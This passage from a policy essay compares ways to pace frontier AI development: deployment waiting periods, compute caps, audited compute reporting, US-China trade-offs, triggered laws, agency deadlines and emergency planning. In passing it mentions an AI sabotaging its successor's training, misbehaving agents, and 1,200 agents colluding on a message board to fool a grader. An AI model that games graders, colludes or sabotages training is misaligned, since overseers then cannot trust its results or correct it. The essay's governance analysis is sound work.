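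The rule also has to be written so that companies can't easily get around it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers one of the more detailed designs. During training, a company would regularly save a version of the model and send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of it. Employees could only test that version for safety until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused research ideas pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to repair a model already doing damage.

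The rule would apply once a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If each model were compared only with the previous version, a company could avoid the wait by keeping every improvement just below the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, for example, four steps of 9 percent would make a model 41 percent better without triggering a wait.

### Taking chips away from research

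Limiting the computing power that companies use for research to make AI more capable would probably give institutions more time to learn. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping this use at 15 percent of a company's computing power. In the paper's illustration, a company without a cap uses 64 percent for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under the cap, most of the difference would go to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

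A simple check suggests that a year is at least the right order of magnitude. A cut from 64 percent to 15 percent divides the computing power for research by 4.3. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, it would fall by about half, and a one-year takeoff would last about two years. This ignores the feedback loop, whose strength would also change. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal, and they think the year probably wouldn't be enough by itself. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable.

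A cap on compute for AI R&D slows research immediately, because it leaves fewer chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. A waiting period before deploying new models has little effect until models improve quickly, when being a few months out of date starts to matter a lot. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

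In August, the AI Futures Project had set out a wider choice of measures in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The plan would start with a temporary pause and then move to one of two longer-lasting rules. The first rule would make companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, for instance, and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with few exceptions. Because a company has little reason to make discoveries it must share with competitors, auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety. The second rule would allow only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to help with AI research, a wait at least three times as long as the one Amodei proposes. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage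 the training of its successor.

Their eventual ideal is a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating how dangerous each company's activities are. The example they give is a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month. Over a year, that adds up to

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 percent,

which shows how hard it would be to pick a number the public would accept. They concede that such a rule takes longer to prepare and is easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse, because estimates of risk are subjective.

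A company could also do much more safety research without delaying AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the assumed risk of going at full speed. The best tested rule that also slowed capabilities research lowered the chance by at most about one more percentage point.

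On those numbers, pacing looks almost pointless as a way to protect people from a company's own AI. But Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed, and the results depend on how much service it assumes customers give up. The model also leaves out lawmaking. A parliament would have no more sitting days even if extra chips let a company learn in a month what would otherwise take a year.

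### Could anyone check?

A company with a cap on its capability research would have a strong reason to call that research something else, or to do it on chips that no auditor knows about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods have the same problem, because an auditor can hardly confirm that a new model is idle without knowing how all the company's chips are being used. He therefore wants companies to start by reporting how they use their computing power and letting outsiders check the reports.

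A company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person responsible. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they made AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An auditor would then verify the report.

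Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer web version of their proposal, admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. They think more thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent, which would weaken the cap without making it useless. They have not tested the method at a company, and sorting the jobs may be the hardest part, since much safety research also makes models more useful.

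### China and the case for a pause

Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he would like one or two extra years. If the United States slowed down for that long and China did not, it would lose its lead before the time was up.

Parrack (2026) gives the most developed answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He thinks the lead in models matters less than the lead in chips, where he puts the American advantage at about nine to one, because a country with more chips will have more researchers as AI takes over research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. The American company could slow down for a while and catch up later, or match China's pace with some of its chips and use the rest for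 safety and security.

Parrack adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release by going at full speed. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If a steadier pace had avoided some of these problems, it might have set the company back little overall. Pacing would also give American companies time to protect their models, since a lead is worth very little if another state can steal the models overnight.

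The argument depends on American export controls continuing to work. It also compares nine American chips with one Chinese chip, although no American company has all nine. If China pooled its chips in a single project and American companies stayed separate, the advantage of any one of them would be much smaller. Parrack considers both objections. They seem to me to be reasons for limiting how long the United States slows down by itself, not for refusing to slow down at all. <br>

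American pacing would probably also slow China somewhat. Lifland and Halstead's group points out that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their answers, and could copy their algorithms if they stole the models. Weaker American models would leave less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room for reasonable precautions.

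Amodei nevertheless rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks AI will do a great deal of good, and he believes people can build it safely. The AI Futures Project disagrees about the last point. Its members don't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI helping. They think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. On that view, a national slowdown only provides time to negotiate an international one.

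They would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard for an agreement. The Project's own version, Plan A, is an international effort to pace AI as part of a broader package of policies. If China refused every agreement, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. The extra time could then run to years, enough to pass a strict law and possibly to try again if the first attempt failed.

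The weak point is that such an agreement would be hard to reach. The treaty that followed Chernobyl within months required very little of its members, whereas an AI treaty would require two rivals to hold back their most valuable technology and let each other verify that they had. The hotline-style channel that the two governments announced in September is a beginning, but it doesn't limit anything.

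Some people think a single company should pause frontier training without waiting for others. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional version, in which a company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else followed. The company could define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition for a whole industry. Irving acknowledges that a conditional pause is difficult in another way, because the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really responding, and companies aren't used to acting on evidence like that.

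Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing because governments can slow AI when it threatens to overwhelm institutions and let it speed up again when they feel secure. He also expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not they are ready, and thinks they will use a bad method if nobody works out a good one now.

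### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can agree now on a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. American stock exchanges adopted rules of this kind after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. That happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide during the panic whether to stop trading.

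An AI law could work similarly. Congress might pass a 90-day waiting period that starts when models reach a certain score on a capability index, or when AI does a certain share of a company's research. Lifland and colleagues suggest adjusting limits on computing power in this way, keeping some tests private so that companies can't train their models to pass them. Agreeing on a text and enacting it would take just as long, but legislators would do that work before the danger arrives, leaving only measurement and compliance for afterwards. They would still have to begin at once to have a chance of being ready in time.

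Measuring AI is much harder than measuring share prices. The uncertainty in one model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can equal half a year of progress, which is as long as the shorter response windows. A law would have to specify who does the measuring and, if the trigger were the pace of progress, which baseline to use. Anthropic and METR chose different baselines.

The level of the trigger also matters. Many people in the industry would require a company to stop only when it can't convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors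 under commercial pressure may approve almost anything. An earlier trigger avoids some of these problems, but it also slows models that would have done no harm.

### When the agency is late

A law passed in time can still fail if the responsible agency does not finish writing the detailed rules, as happened for years with parts of Dodd-Frank. American agencies missed over 1,400 of the deadlines Congress set them between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total.

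Congress found a partial remedy in the hazardous-waste law of 1984, which required the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards, in stages, for how companies had to treat dangerous waste before burying it. If the agency had not set a standard for a waste by the final deadline in May 1990, companies could no longer bury that waste at all. Delay normally suits an industry that dislikes a rule, but this provision, which lawyers call a hammer, gave companies a reason to want the standards on time. The agency issued its last group of standards on the day of the deadline.

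An AI law could give an agency six months to publish testing standards and, if the agency missed that deadline, require a 90-day wait before any new frontier model could be used to help with AI research. This would shorten the last stage of the cycle, from enactment to compliance. Companies would then have a reason to help the agency finish the standards.

A hammer can also produce a hurried rule that meets the deadline but achieves little else. Many scholars have focused on such penalties, but *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) argues for a "carrot approach". And a hammer doesn't shorten a long schedule. The waste law gave the agency five and a half years for its last group of standards, longer than most of the response windows forecast for AI. A six-month deadline would work only if officials had already done much of the technical work.

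### Seeing the danger sooner

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated AI research. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which numbers to report. The new reports would include AI's share of research contributions, how fast algorithms are improving, and any incidents with internal systems. They would also cover how companies divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which would help economists estimate r. Such reports shorten D, and in a case like GPT-4's they could save as much time as a long waiting period without slowing research.

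Written reports let the company control what officials see. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments also consider placing independent auditors inside some companies, as American regulators do with nuclear plants and large banks. The auditors would need the authority to tell a regulator about a problem immediately, or the information would arrive no sooner than a quarterly summary.

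Congress could shorten the time needed for both recognition and agreement by setting up a joint committee on AI, as it did for nuclear energy in 1946. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee fully informed, including about secret work. Members could propose the same bill to both chambers, so Congress didn't need two committees to learn the subject separately. A similar committee for AI could see companies' confidential data and keep draft laws ready.

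But the nuclear committee's members became some of the strongest supporters of the industry they oversaw, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A small group with secret information can act quickly partly because few others can challenge it. Publishing such a group's draft laws, even if its evidence stayed secret, would let more people challenge it.

### Plans, exercises and AI assistants

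An emergency plan shortens the time between recognising a problem and acting on it. Chan and colleagues propose plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. To prepare for a loss of control, officials could agree with data-centre operators beforehand on how to pause particular research jobs without switching off everything else. A plan might also have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, if it had required OpenAI's staff to preserve the evidence from the July outage and find out what the agents had been doing.

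Chan and colleagues also recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. These come closest to letting institutions learn without living through the danger. Ministers who are given 20 minutes in a game to decide whether to shut down a data centre will at least find out which numbers they can't get and which powers they don't have. But the players can be surprised only by events the designers thought of. An exercise written in early 2026 might well have included a stolen model, but probably not 1,200 agents using a message board to fool a grader.

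AI could help governments draft laws and write detailed rules faster by comparing drafts, summarising thousands of public comments and looking for loopholes. It would help much less with bargaining. Suppose drafting and analysis took a third of the 23 months that SB 53 needed. If AI did all that work instantly, more than 15 months would remain, most of them spent persuading people and waiting for scheduled dates.

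Making government faster also makes it safer only if courts, legislatures and the public keep up. Chan and colleagues want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches, to publish the instructions that government AI follows, and to give citizens AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses. If the executive gets capable AI assistants years before the legislature does, it will be able to act more easily and will be harder to stop.

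### Who decides on the pace?

The best argument against writing rules in advance is that they may address the wrong danger, as the first draft of the AI Act and Anthropic's early lists of safety requirements partly did. This is a good reason to be wary of detailed technical requirements, but it applies much less to reporting duties, waiting periods and outside access, which are useful even against dangers nobody has foreseen.

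Katja Grace (2026) goes further, arguing in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people worry far too much about bad rules. She thinks too much regulation of AI would do very little harm compared with too little, and that a badly aimed rule usually slows AI by accident. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She is probably right that too little regulation risks more than too much if catastrophe is a serious possibility. But a bad rule can do worse than slow AI down, for instance by using up the political will for a better one or by driving research to places where nobody monitors it.

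Emergency powers are riskier. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one, and the restriction on Anthropic's models in June makes that worry plausible. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models, but only through a defined administrative process that prevents secret and arbitrary decisions. Such a process takes time, but a law could partly reconcile speed with these safeguards by letting officials impose restrictions immediately for a few weeks and requiring published reasons and a court's approval for anything longer. Automatic triggers also leave less room for favouritism, because the same score has the same consequences for every company.

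Letting companies set the pace themselves would be no better. They know the most about the technology, but they earn money by going fast, and people who own no shares in them bear much of the risk. Amodei accepts that voluntary steps are not enough. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Letting states go further would also affect timing, because California has so far passed and applied AI laws faster than Congress.

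Voluntary steps can still help legislators. Larsen and Dean expect that a law requiring companies to report their computing power will be quicker to write and will work better if companies have already built and tested a reporting system. Legislators could also learn from Anthropic's 14-day wait which models the rule should cover and what kinds of work employees try to exempt. But Anthropic can end that experiment at any time, and legislators will learn little from it unless the company publishes what happened.
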